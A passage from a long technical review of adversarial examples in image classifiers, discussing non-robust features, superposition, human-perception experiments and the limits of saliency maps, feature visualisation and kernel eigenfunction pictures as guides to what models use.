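Averaging also can't separate noise from a useful pattern that few networks learn, because it weakens both. If a tenth of the networks use a pattern, it appears in the average at a tenth of its strength. But a random-looking pattern common to all 270 networks would keep its full strength, so the averages are good evidence that the largest shared part of these untargeted perturbations has the shape of an object.

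### Small pieces of readable patterns

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest why networks might share readable shapes but differ in detail. A network can recognise a dog by its whole outline or by something small, such as the texture of its nose. The small pattern predicts the label because it occurs with the large one, but it means little to people on its own, and a slight change can disrupt it. Many small patterns would work equally well, so different networks may rely on different ones.

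Non-robust features might instead respond to quirks of the dataset unrelated to readable patterns. To test this, Springer and colleagues combined two of the retraining experiments. They trained networks on perturbed images with the wrong labels, which should teach only non-robust features, and tested them on "robustified" photographs, in which only robust features should match the label. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should do no better than guessing.

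The researchers reconstructed the test photographs from the internal values of one ordinary network and four robust ones, which were trained against perturbations with maximum L2 norms ranging from 1/16 to 1. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11.1% on the nine ImageNet classes.

| Dataset and training labels | Original test images | Rebuilt from ordinary network | Rebuilt from robust networks |
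|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random targets | 46.8% | 38.8% | 21.4–23.4% |
| CIFAR-10, fixed swap | 21.9% | 31.8% | 11.1–14.3% |
| ImageNet, random targets | 49.2% | 24.8% | 24.3–31.4% |
| ImageNet, fixed swap | 38.3% | 25.4% | 21.8–24.4% |

The fixed swap is again the stricter test. Its result is clear on ImageNet, at about twice the rate of guessing. On CIFAR-10 it is only one to four percentage points above guessing, so any link between the two kinds of feature looks weak there.

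Another problem is that the rebuilding process probably leaves some non-robust patterns in the test images, since networks trained on robustified images seem to learn non-robust features again. A network could use those patterns to do better than chance even if they had no connection with the readable ones.

In the same study, an ordinary network correctly labelled 58.3% of the CIFAR-10 images when they were rebuilt from another ordinary network, but 79.9% when they were rebuilt from a slightly robust one. Targeted perturbations from slightly robust networks also fooled other architectures much more often. Networks therefore seem more likely to share features that withstand small attacks, which agrees with the readable shapes in Menn and colleagues' averages.

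### How overlapping features could look like noise

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose a different source for the noise. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. On their account, a perturbation looks like noise because it attacks many features whose only relation to the target is that they overlap with it.

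An arrangement described by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, is small enough to work through. Suppose a layer has only two units but stores three features: wheel, wing and window. Each feature has a direction of length 1, and the directions are 120° apart, so the inner product of any two is −1/2. If the features are present in amounts $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the network's reading for "wheel" is

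$$a_1-\tfrac12a_2-\tfrac12a_3$$

When a photograph contains only a wing, the reading for "wheel" is negative, and the network can set negative values to zero. Overlap between features therefore does little harm as long as they rarely occur together.

An attacker can change all three amounts at once. If the root of the summed squared changes may not exceed $\varepsilon$, the best way to raise the reading is

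$$\delta=\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1.5}}\,\big(1,\,-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac12\big)$$

This raises the reading by $1.22\,\varepsilon$, compared with $\varepsilon$ if every feature had its own dimension. A third of the squared change goes into the wing and the window, which are unrelated to wheels.

The effect grows as more features share the same number of dimensions. If $d$ features of length 1 are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the best attack is $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as effective as it would be without overlap, and only $m/d$ of its squared change goes into the target feature. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the attack is 2.2 times as effective, and 80% of the squared change is spread over the other 99 features.

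Suppose each feature has its own pattern of pixels, and these patterns are equally strong and at right angles to one another. A picture of this perturbation would then contain the target's pattern plus 99 others, each typically a fifth as strong and some of them reversed. Each pattern might be readable alone, but the 99 together would be twice as strong as the target's pattern, and so many overlaid shapes would probably look like noise.

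### Tests on toy models

Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 input values into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. These models store more features when nonzero values are rarer. Across 30 models, vulnerability to attack rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In the models they compared, the average overlap was about twice as large without adversarial training.

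Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best attack in advance and checked whether gradient attacks would find it. In their task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A linear network first compresses the input with a matrix $W_e$ and then scores each class $c$ with a direction $w_c$. To push an input from class $j$ towards class $k$, the best perturbation is

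$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^\top(w_k-w_j)$$

With 6 classes in 2 dimensions, the perturbations that projected gradient descent found had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with those given by this formula. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the similarity was 0.92, compared with 0 for random directions. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the directions no longer overlapped and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

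In the task behind the last result, every input value is genuine evidence for its class, so the data contain no fragile shortcuts. The fragility must therefore come from the way the network stores the classes. Photographs may well contain fragile shortcuts, so the same result might not hold for them.

Results on this task also suggest that perturbations transfer when networks arrange their directions similarly. When the inputs were unrelated, each network arranged its directions differently, and only 5% of attacks worked on another copy. When related classes tended to be active together, the copies settled on nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

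*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* used the same kind of model as Gorton and Lewis, but with 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. At all four levels of sparsity, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 faint features. At the two highest levels, the ordinary model kept all 100.

That match follows largely from the numbers chosen. The strong values are multiplied by 6 and the faint ones by 0.2. At the highest level of sparsity, a typical input has a length of about 9, and the attack may change it by a tenth of that (0.9). No faint value exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can erase or add any of them. The paper notes that its results can depend on the ratio between strong and faint values.

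### Tests on image networks

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on photographs and narrowed the layer just before the class scores. They compared how strongly a perturbation pushed each class in pixel space with how much that class's direction overlapped with the attack. They left out the original class and the target because those two would match automatically. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions. In one attack that turned a truck into a "car", the perturbation also suppressed "horse" and amplified "ship", as expected from the overlaps.

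With 10 dimensions, one for each class, the correlation was only 0.16. The narrowest networks also classified poorly, with 58.7% accuracy against 89.3% for the widest. Shi and colleagues point out that robustness to attack stayed low and roughly flat as the layer narrowed. Overlap between the classes therefore shapes the attack when the layer has few dimensions, but networks with little overlap are still easy to fool.

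Overlap can also occur without a deliberately narrow layer. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made a transformer use only about 6 of its 384 dimensions, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Class directions can be read from a network's weights, but its other features have to be estimated. Gorton and Lewis estimated them in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that reconstruct a layer's activity from a few directions at a time, chosen from a long list. The autoencoders reconstructed activity more accurately for robust networks than for ordinary ones. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign that robust networks have less superposition, although reconstruction accuracy is an indirect measure of it.

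They also counted how many of these directions were active in 100,000 images. At the last stage of the network, ordinary images activated 126 on average, and images attacked with projected gradient descent activated 351. The account predicts such an increase, because the attack should push many features at once. But images attacked in a single step activated only 128, and an autoencoder might need extra directions for any unfamiliar input. A comparison with random noise of the same size would help separate these explanations.

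Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that robustness can increase without a fall in superposition. They also used sparse autoencoders, but measured how evenly the activity was spread over the directions:

$$F=e^{-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is direction $i$'s share of the total activity, so four equally active directions give $F=4$. In two-class tasks, adversarial training raised $F$ by up to a factor of two. In ten-class tasks it lowered $F$ by up to 60%, mainly in networks with little capacity, but wide versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 gained features in their later layers.

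This may be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's result, because ImageNet is a much harder task and might force a network of the same size to drop features. However, the two studies measure different things, and Bereska and colleagues' results count against the simple claim that networks become robust by reducing superposition.

### Patterns in the data or in the network

According to Ilyas and colleagues, the photographs contain predictive patterns that are fragile in themselves. Stevinson and colleagues instead attribute the fragility to how the network represents features. In their account, the same feature could be robust if it had its own direction and fragile if it overlapped with directions that matter to the decision.

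The fixed-shift experiment is hard to explain by overlap alone. If the perturbations exploited only overlaps specific to one network, a new network should have learned nothing from them, as with the "bugs" that Nakkiran built. Gorton and Lewis answer that the perturbations contain mixtures of features that are useful in their own right. In the example with 100 features, 20% of the squared change was the target's own pattern, which occurs in ordinary photographs. The other 80% would help a new network only if that network's features overlapped in a similar way.

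There is some evidence that features overlap in similar ways across networks. On CIFAR-10, Stevinson and colleagues found that the overlaps between class directions correlated at 0.80 to 0.99 across copies. But most of the noise in Menn and colleagues' pictures disappeared when they averaged over networks, and noise caused by such consistent overlaps would have remained. Perhaps the overlaps between classes are similar across networks, while those between finer features vary.

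A feature can also be fragile or look random without superposition. The linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s had both properties, although it has no hidden layer in which features could share dimensions. Infinitely wide networks have plenty of dimensions, so superposition probably doesn't explain the late eigenfunctions that Tsilivis and Kempe drew.

In an ordinary network, though, both accounts can be true. Photographs may contain many faint patterns that help with prediction, and a network that learns them all has to represent them in overlapping directions. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* describes adversarial training as the reverse process, in which the network drops the fragile patterns and the remaining ones overlap less.

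The two accounts differ in what researchers should find when they split a noisy picture into the separate features it pushes. If the noise comes from superposition, the pieces should be readable. If the data contain patterns with disordered signs, like the static in the linear toy model, some of the pieces should still look random.

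## Experiments with human observers

Only tests with people can settle whether a pattern is readable. Such tests can support three different claims: that people cannot detect the pattern, that they see it clearly but cannot name it (as with television static), or that it influences their choices without their noticing. Calling a non-robust feature random is a claim of the second kind.

Several of the studies report effect sizes as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages, or between an average and chance, divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

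### Whether people notice the changes

People often notice perturbations at the usual limits. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether images had perturbations. The participants almost always missed changes of 1/255 but noticed changes of 4/255 and 8/255 fairly often. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight people judged single images as "original" or "modified", so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They called 91.5% of untouched images original, but only 11.5% and 19.2% of the images altered by two attacks on pixel values. The sample is very small, though the difference is large.

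The eye limits what people can detect. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that people see fine detail only in about the central 5 degrees of the visual field, while a network receives the whole image at full resolution. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, add that people are less sensitive than computers to faint contrast. Some perturbations are too small to change any pixel value on a monitor.

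Visibility also depends on the photograph underneath. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, tested this with eigenvectors. Let $f(x)$ be the list of a model's internal responses to a photograph $x$. They computed the matrix

$$J=\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

Its eigenvectors are pixel patterns, and the model responds most strongly to the pattern with the largest eigenvalue. If human vision worked like the model, the faintest visible strength of a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ would be proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. A pattern with eigenvalue 1 would need to be ten times as strong as one with eigenvalue 100 to be visible.

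Ten people viewed six photographs with added patterns from six layers of the network VGG-16. They saw the original and the altered photograph for one second each and chose the more distorted one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers estimated the pattern strength at which people were right 75% of the time. Early layers predicted these strengths better than later layers did.

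In a second test with 19 people, a model of early vision with 12 adjustable values did better than a network with 436,908. The researchers had fitted both to the same ratings of distorted images. The smaller model scales its responses by local brightness and contrast, which would help explain why a faint pattern is harder to see in grass than in a clear sky.

These limits can't explain why a feature's gradient picture looks random, because the picture shows the pattern by itself at full contrast. People can see the pattern, so something else must explain why they fail to name it.

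### Guessing a machine's label

Zhou and Firestone tested how people name images that look like nonsense but that a network labels confidently. In several experiments, the images came from an earlier project that had altered patterns step by step until a network called them, for example, a "bagel". In most of the experiments, participants knew that a machine had labelled the images and tried to guess its answer. The images stayed on the screen until participants responded.

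The experiments recruited 1,800 people, and the table counts those who remained after exclusions. The mean agreement comes from a reanalysis by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

| Images and choices | People | People above chance | Mean agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: machine's label or a random one | 185 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
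| Patterns: machine's first or second choice | 181 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns: 48 labels, guess the machine's | 161 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns: 48 labels, "What is this?" | 174 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static: eight images to match to a label | 167 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits: nine digits | 164 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs altered in one corner: two labels | 195 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
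| Objects with altered surfaces: two labels | 368 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Zhou and Firestone emphasised how many people scored above chance. Dujmović and colleagues object that this does not measure how often people agreed with the machine. With 48 images and 48 labels, random guessing gives one match on average. Anyone with two or more matches counted as agreeing with the machine, and so did half of those with exactly one. By that rule, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on half of the images or more. Still, mean agreement was about five times chance, so people got some information from the images.

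Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from colours and simple shapes. To test this, they showed 200 people ten of the patterns, each with four labels, one of which was the network's, so random guessing would match the network 25% of the time. When the other three labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time ($d$ = 1.54). When the researchers chose alternatives that also suited the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5% ($d$ = 0.30). For example, the alternatives for a bright orange curve that the network labelled "volcano" included "lighter" and "table lamp".

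Random alternative labels make the task easy and hand-picked ones make it hard, so neither set is neutral. But the comparison suggests people could narrow down the possible labels without recognising a particular object. Zhou and Firestone also doubted that their participants had truly recognised most of the images.

The choice of images had an even larger effect. The original project had made five patterns for each label, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which looked most and least like the labelled object. Another 200 people then did the four-label task with random alternatives. Those shown the patterns judged most like the object scored well above chance ($d$ = 2.01), and those shown the patterns judged least like it scored well below chance ($d$ = 0.99). The network's confidence was the same for both sets.

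### Images that look like static

The static images most resemble the random-looking pictures of kernel features. Zhou and Firestone's participants saw eight static images at once, together with a label and five photographs of the labelled object, and chose the best match. They did better than chance, but Zhou and Firestone note that close inspection often reveals a small "object" near the centre. Participants also improved over the eight trials, perhaps through practice, or perhaps because the same eight images appeared every time and they could rule out those they had already chosen.

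Dujmović and colleagues made new static images that one of two networks labelled confidently, and asked people to pick the best match from three options. Agreement was at chance for both networks and not significantly above it for any single image. In another experiment, 198 people chose among ten digits for noise-like images that a network confidently classified as digits, and their agreement with the network was also at chance.

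These results are the best evidence that a network can confidently label an image that is fully visible but meaningless to people. They don't show that any single feature is unreadable, because each image was made to raise a whole network's score for a class and so may combine many features. When Menn and colleagues averaged perturbations over many networks, people could usually name the object.

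### Faint patterns and reliance on shape

Zhou and Firestone suggest that people may miss some perturbations because of the limits of their eyesight, not because they recognise objects differently from networks. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that this is the main reason. The same procedure produced some patterns that people could match to the label and others that they could not, and there is no obvious reason why only the second kind would depend on details too faint to see. Networks also make mistakes after changes that people can easily see, such as to an image's colours or an object's pose.

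Dujmović and colleagues conclude that networks often rely on features that people see but ignore, because people recognise objects mainly by shape. They cite an experiment in which researchers added one informative pixel per class to CIFAR-10 images. Networks learned to classify the images by that pixel and ignored everything else.

The two explanations can both be right, because they apply to different images. Poor sensitivity to contrast and fine detail can explain why people miss a change of 1/255 in a photograph. Reliance on shape better explains why some patterns remain meaningless to people even at full contrast. A pattern outside the range of 28 to 56 ripples per image, which Shao and colleagues call the "human channel", could also be visible to people and useful to a network but contribute little to how people recognise objects.

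### Perturbations that shift people's choices

A pattern that people can't name might still affect what they see. Elsayed and colleagues gave ten networks an extra layer that blurs images roughly as the eye does, then used all ten together to build perturbations. They showed the perturbed images to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast masks. The participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 levels out of 255, which is enough to notice.

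As a control, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. This preserves its strength and texture but breaks its alignment with the object. They report that people's error rate was about 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the aligned perturbations than with the flipped ones ($d$ = 0.66).

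Aligned perturbations might simply hide more of the animal, so Elsayed and colleagues also used photographs of neither class, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". People who had to choose between "cat" and "dog" picked the target class more than half the time, as did people choosing within each of the other two pairs of classes.

The perturbations generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. But when Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task with 50 people and no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with aligned perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones ($d$ = 0.45). They accept that hidden details may explain part of the original effect.

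Veerabadran and colleagues then tested smaller perturbations, from 2 to 16 levels, made using six networks. People compared two versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Versions compared | People | Choices above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed to look more or less like the photograph's own class | 389 | 3–5 points |
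| Perturbed towards another class, or with that perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5–7 points |
| Perturbed towards one wrong class or another | 389 | 5–7 points |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over all perturbation sizes. Even changes of 2 levels had a detectable effect, with $d$ between 0.18 and 0.20. In the third experiment, people followed these smallest perturbations 52% of the time, while a network not used to make them did so 85.3% of the time.

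The third experiment is the most convincing because the question changed while the images stayed the same. People tended to choose one image when asked which version looked more like a cat, and the other when asked which looked more like a truck. A general preference for sharper or less distorted images can't explain that.

It is less clear whether participants noticed the influence. People made few errors when they classified single perturbed images, so the perturbations did not change what the photographs appeared to show. But in the comparison task, participants saw two versions side by side and were looking for a difference. In a control experiment, people judged the aligned versions more distorted than the mirrored ones, so they evidently saw some of the changes.

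The influence may also come from faint shapes rather than random-looking patterns. Perturbations built from several networks at once probably contain less of each network's own noise. In a further test with 396 people, perturbations from vision transformers were more convincing than those from convolutional networks ($d$ = 0.91). The transformers' perturbations contained stronger edges, and people tended to prefer the image with the stronger edges, although the correlation was only 0.16.

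### Ordinary and robust networks compared

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared perturbations of the same size from ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal, so random guessing would be correct about 11% of the time. The perturbations had an L2 norm of at most 30, which is about 20 levels out of 255 if the change is spread evenly over the image.

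Perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 did not make people more likely to choose the target class. Those from adversarially trained versions of the same architecture led people to choose the target about 60% of the time. Both kinds of perturbation had the same size limit, so size can't explain the difference. Viewing time doesn't seem to explain it either, since related tests gave similar results between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

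The result for the ordinary network is compatible with the small shifts that Veerabadran and colleagues found. They built their perturbations from several networks, and comparing two nearly identical images is a more sensitive test than naming what one image shows.

Robust networks still classify some images very differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for images on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, such as one that the first called a lion and the second a race car. They used an image generator to keep the images fairly object-like. Sixty people chose between the two labels at their own pace, and each of the 1,008 images was judged by ten of them.

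The four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on images made to target them, where guessing gives 50%. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. The average over the four networks had to be 50%, because on each trial exactly one of two networks matched the person. A network that shared people's judgements could still have scored far above the others, but none of the four did.

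A fairer comparison used 17 robust networks that had not been used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while pairs of participants agreed 81.3% of the time. Readable perturbations therefore show that people and robust networks respond to some of the same patterns, but not that they have the same boundaries between classes.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) studied images altered until they look like coloured noise, which an ordinary network still labels correctly with almost complete confidence. A pilot test with five people supported the expected gap between people and the network, but it was too small to measure the gap well. At one perturbation size, a second network correctly labelled only about 36% of the CIFAR-10 images on average, so the patterns that preserved the label were often specific to one network.

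### No tests of kernel eigenfunctions

No published study seems to have shown people pictures of kernel eigenfunctions and tested what they saw. The closest work is by Berardino and colleagues, but they used eigenvectors of a different matrix, which describes how a model's responses change with the pixels of one photograph. They also didn't test whether people could name the patterns, only whether people could see them.

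*Neural Eigenfunctions Are Structured Representation Learners* (2022) includes pictures of the first eight eigenfunctions that a network learned for another kind of kernel on ImageNet. The researchers blurred the images during the search to encourage recognisable patterns, and judged the results themselves. They found distinct patterns but said precise information was hard to make out.

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), 191 people studied pictures of what a network unit responds to, then predicted which of two partly covered copies of a photograph would activate the unit more. Researchers could run a similar test with useful kernel features, useless ones and real noise. Without such a test, the claim that useful non-robust kernel features look random rests on Tsilivis and Kempe's own inspection of their pictures.

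## Whether human readability is a guide to what a model uses

A test with volunteers could show whether people can read a feature, but not whether a model uses it. A model uses a pattern if removing only that pattern would change the model's answers. When one feature is removed from a kernel machine, the mean squared change in its outputs on the training images is $r_i^2$, where $r_i$ is the correlation between the feature's eigenvector and the labels. A feature with a correlation of 0.1 therefore supplies 1% of the squared output, whether its picture looks like a horizon or like static.

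Ordinary networks have no such simple sum, and judging pictures by eye is not a reliable substitute. There is evidence against inferring that a model uses what a clear picture shows, and different evidence against inferring that it ignores the pattern in a noisy one.

### Clear pictures that hardly depend on the network

A saliency map marks the parts of a photograph that supposedly mattered to a network's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested such maps by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and redrawing the map after each step. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of those labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests.

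Plain gradient pictures changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, gave almost the same picture however many layers they randomised. Its pictures looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

Maps that multiply the gradient by the photograph were misleading in a different way. The correlation between the signed values of the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the researchers began randomising layers, but a bird remained visible after they had randomised many, because it came from the photograph. Similarly, if we multiply a white digit on a black background by random numbers, the background stays black and the digit still shows. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows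 a 3 that is visible in the map of a network fitted to randomised data.

The architecture can also make edges appear in a gradient map without any training. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a network with one small random filter. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active, and the set of active units changes at edges but not in plain areas.

Follow-up work mostly agrees with these results but shows limits to what the test can prove. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, of the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradient computation unmodified respond to randomised weights. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites Yona and Greenfeld's demonstration that the test's outcome depends on the data distribution, so the test alone can't rank methods.

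Shuffling the labels changes only the strength and sign of infinite-width kernel features, so pictures of these features would necessarily fail the label test. Each picture shows a pattern the machine can use, but only $r_i$ shows how much the machine uses it.

Readability scores have the same problem as pictures. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models and scored how well automatic descriptions fitted the directions the autoencoders found. In many settings, models with random weights scored about as well as trained ones. A random network still passes on information about which words it received, so some of its directions may be easy to describe even though it has learned nothing.

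### Changing the picture without changing the classifier

Feature visualisation searches for an image that strongly activates one unit of a network. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which these images are unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that occur during a search. If one unit responds to feathers and another to doughnuts, a new output unit can use this classifier to copy the feather unit for photographs and the doughnut unit for everything else. The new unit recognises feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut.

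They did this for every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image network. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they made all 512 units in a layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly identical pictures without changing the network's accuracy.

Such circuits have to be built deliberately, so the researchers also examined an unaltered Inception-V1. They compared the network's internal activity on a class's visualisation with its activity on photographs of that class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualisations' scores stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

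They also proved that the images giving a unit its highest and lowest outputs, even together with those outputs, reveal little about how it responds to other images. Take two functions of one pixel's brightness, $f(x)=x$ and $g(x)=x^{20}$. Both are lowest for black (0) and highest for white (1), so their visualisations are identical, but at a brightness of 0.9 their outputs are 0.9 and 0.12. For a weighted sum of many pixels, the image with the highest output makes each pixel white or black according to the sign of its weight. It doesn't show the sizes of the weights, but a picture of the gradient does.

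The proof is about what a picture can guarantee in the worst case, and pictures of trained networks may be more reliable than that. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm an explanation. The same caution applies to the recognisable eigenvector images that Loo and colleagues found by a similar search. It would be useful to check whether those images cause the same activity as photographs do.

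### A network whose algorithm is known

It is easier to test whether an unreadable pattern can matter in a network that researchers already understand. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* used networks trained on modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 29, 20 + 15 gives 6, because 35 is 29 plus 6. Earlier researchers had worked out from the weights the algorithm such networks use, so it was possible to compare the eigenvectors with that algorithm instead of judging them by eye.

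The simpler network has one layer of 512 hidden units, which square their inputs. It represents the numbers $a$ and $b$ by waves such as $\cos(2\pi ka/29)$, for whole numbers $k$ from 1 to 14. Squaring a sum of two waves produces their product, and a standard identity turns the product into waves in the sum and the difference:

$$2\cos A\cos B=\cos(A+B)+\cos(A-B)$$

The network then gives each possible answer $q$ a score close to

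$$\sum_{k=1}^{14}\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-q)}{29}$$

All 14 waves peak together at the correct answer, which scores 14. At every other answer they largely cancel, and the score is −0.5.

The trained network's kernel had two blocks of 56 eigenvectors, with a sharp drop in eigenvalue after each. The study compared a block with a family of waves by adding up the squared inner products between the block's eigenvectors and the waves. Each family contains 14 cosines and 14 sines, so a perfect match scores 28.

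| Eigenvectors | Waves in $a$ | Waves in $a+b$ | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 56 | 27.54 | 0.13 | 1.83 |
| 57 to 112 | 0.27 | 26.53 | 1.80 |

The first block also matched the waves in $b$, and the second matched those in $a-b$. The random score is about what we would expect by chance, since the space has 841 dimensions, one for each pair of numbers, and 56 directions span 6.7% of them.

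The table shows that the kernel separates functions of $a$ from functions of $a+b$, but not that it favors waves over other functions of the same variable. Waves of all 14 frequencies can be combined into any function of $a$ that averages zero, including one that only detects whether $a$ equals 3. The labels depend only on $a+b$, so a kernel that adapted to the labels would also match the $a+b$ family. The match with $a-b$ is more informative because the squaring step can explain it but the labels cannot.

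The first block was also present before training. Each input switches on one unit for $a$ and one for $b$, so two inputs have a nonzero inner product only if they share a number. An eigenvector can therefore match part of the known algorithm without the network having learned anything. The second block's match with waves in $a+b$ started low and rose fastest around the time the network suddenly began answering unseen sums correctly.

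A small transformer gave stronger evidence because it uses only a few frequencies, which depend on its random starting weights, so the labels couldn't have determined which ones appeared. In one run these were $k=1$ and $k=12$, so a perfect match scored 4. The study computed a separate kernel for each of several layers, and the top five eigenvectors scored between 3.86 and 3.97, compared with 0.10 to 0.16 for random vectors. But for the output layer, the kernel is the inner product of the network's final internal values, so analysing those values directly would have found the same directions.

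### Static that becomes a wave

One of the transformer's waves shows how a simple pattern can look irregular. For sums of 0, 1, 2 and so on, the values of $\cos(2\pi\cdot12s/29)$ begin

$$1,\;-0.86,\;0.47,\;0.05,\;-0.56,\;0.91,\;-0.99$$

If we instead count in steps of 17 and keep only remainders, the sums are 0, 17, 5, 22 and 10, and the values are 1, 0.98, 0.91, 0.80 and 0.65, which form the start of one smooth wave. The network receives each number as a separate switch, with no information about which number follows which, so the usual order has no special status. Plotting the numbers in a shuffled order would make every wave look like random noise without changing the network.

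A computed eigenvector can look even less orderly when it mixes several waves with nearly equal eigenvalues. The study therefore compared whole blocks of eigenvectors with families of waves.

However, finding an order in which a pattern looks simple proves nothing by itself, because even static becomes a smooth ramp when its pixels are sorted by brightness. The order has to come from a source independent of the pattern, as it did here, where earlier researchers had found the waves in the weights. For photographs, no known algorithm supplies such an order. Principal components may substitute for some kernels, since Karkada and colleagues' formula describes an eigenfunction such as $z_1z_{100}$ in two symbols even though its gradient picture may look like noise.

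The same study also tested Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, on 1,024 short passages from children's stories, looking for eigenvectors that separated one grammatical category, such as verbs, from other words. For 13 of 14 categories, the best eigenvector did better than the best principal component of the model's internal values. For infinitives the scores were 0.9995 and 0.983, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This test can only find features that people have already named. The study describes all its results as correlational, because it never changed an eigenvector's contribution to see whether the model's answers changed.

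The arithmetic results are still a reason not to dismiss a pattern just because it looks random. But they don't show that the late eigenfunctions of image kernels have a hidden order, because the eigenvectors that matched the algorithm came early in the list.

### Whether training has to make models readable

Ilyas and colleagues argue that no explanation can be both readable and faithful while a model relies on non-robust features. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, and a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern. They conclude that researchers cannot fix unreadable explanations after training and must build human preferences into training itself.

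They use a simple model to show how adversarial training could do this. Two classes follow bell curves with averages $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how the pixels vary. The gradient picture of the ordinary classifier is $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so pixels that vary little get large weights. For small enough attacks, adversarial training keeps $\mu$ but replaces $\Sigma$ with

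$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ generally falls as the attack grows. Suppose the class averages differ by the same amount in two independent pixels, whose variances are 1 and 0.01. The ordinary classifier weights the pixels in the ratio 1 to 100. With $\lambda=4$, the ratio becomes about 1 to 4.8, so the gradient picture looks more like the difference between the two classes' average images.

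People will find this picture readable only if they find that difference readable. A model can also resist small changes while using a kernel that is largely unreadable, as Loo and colleagues' most robust linear model did.

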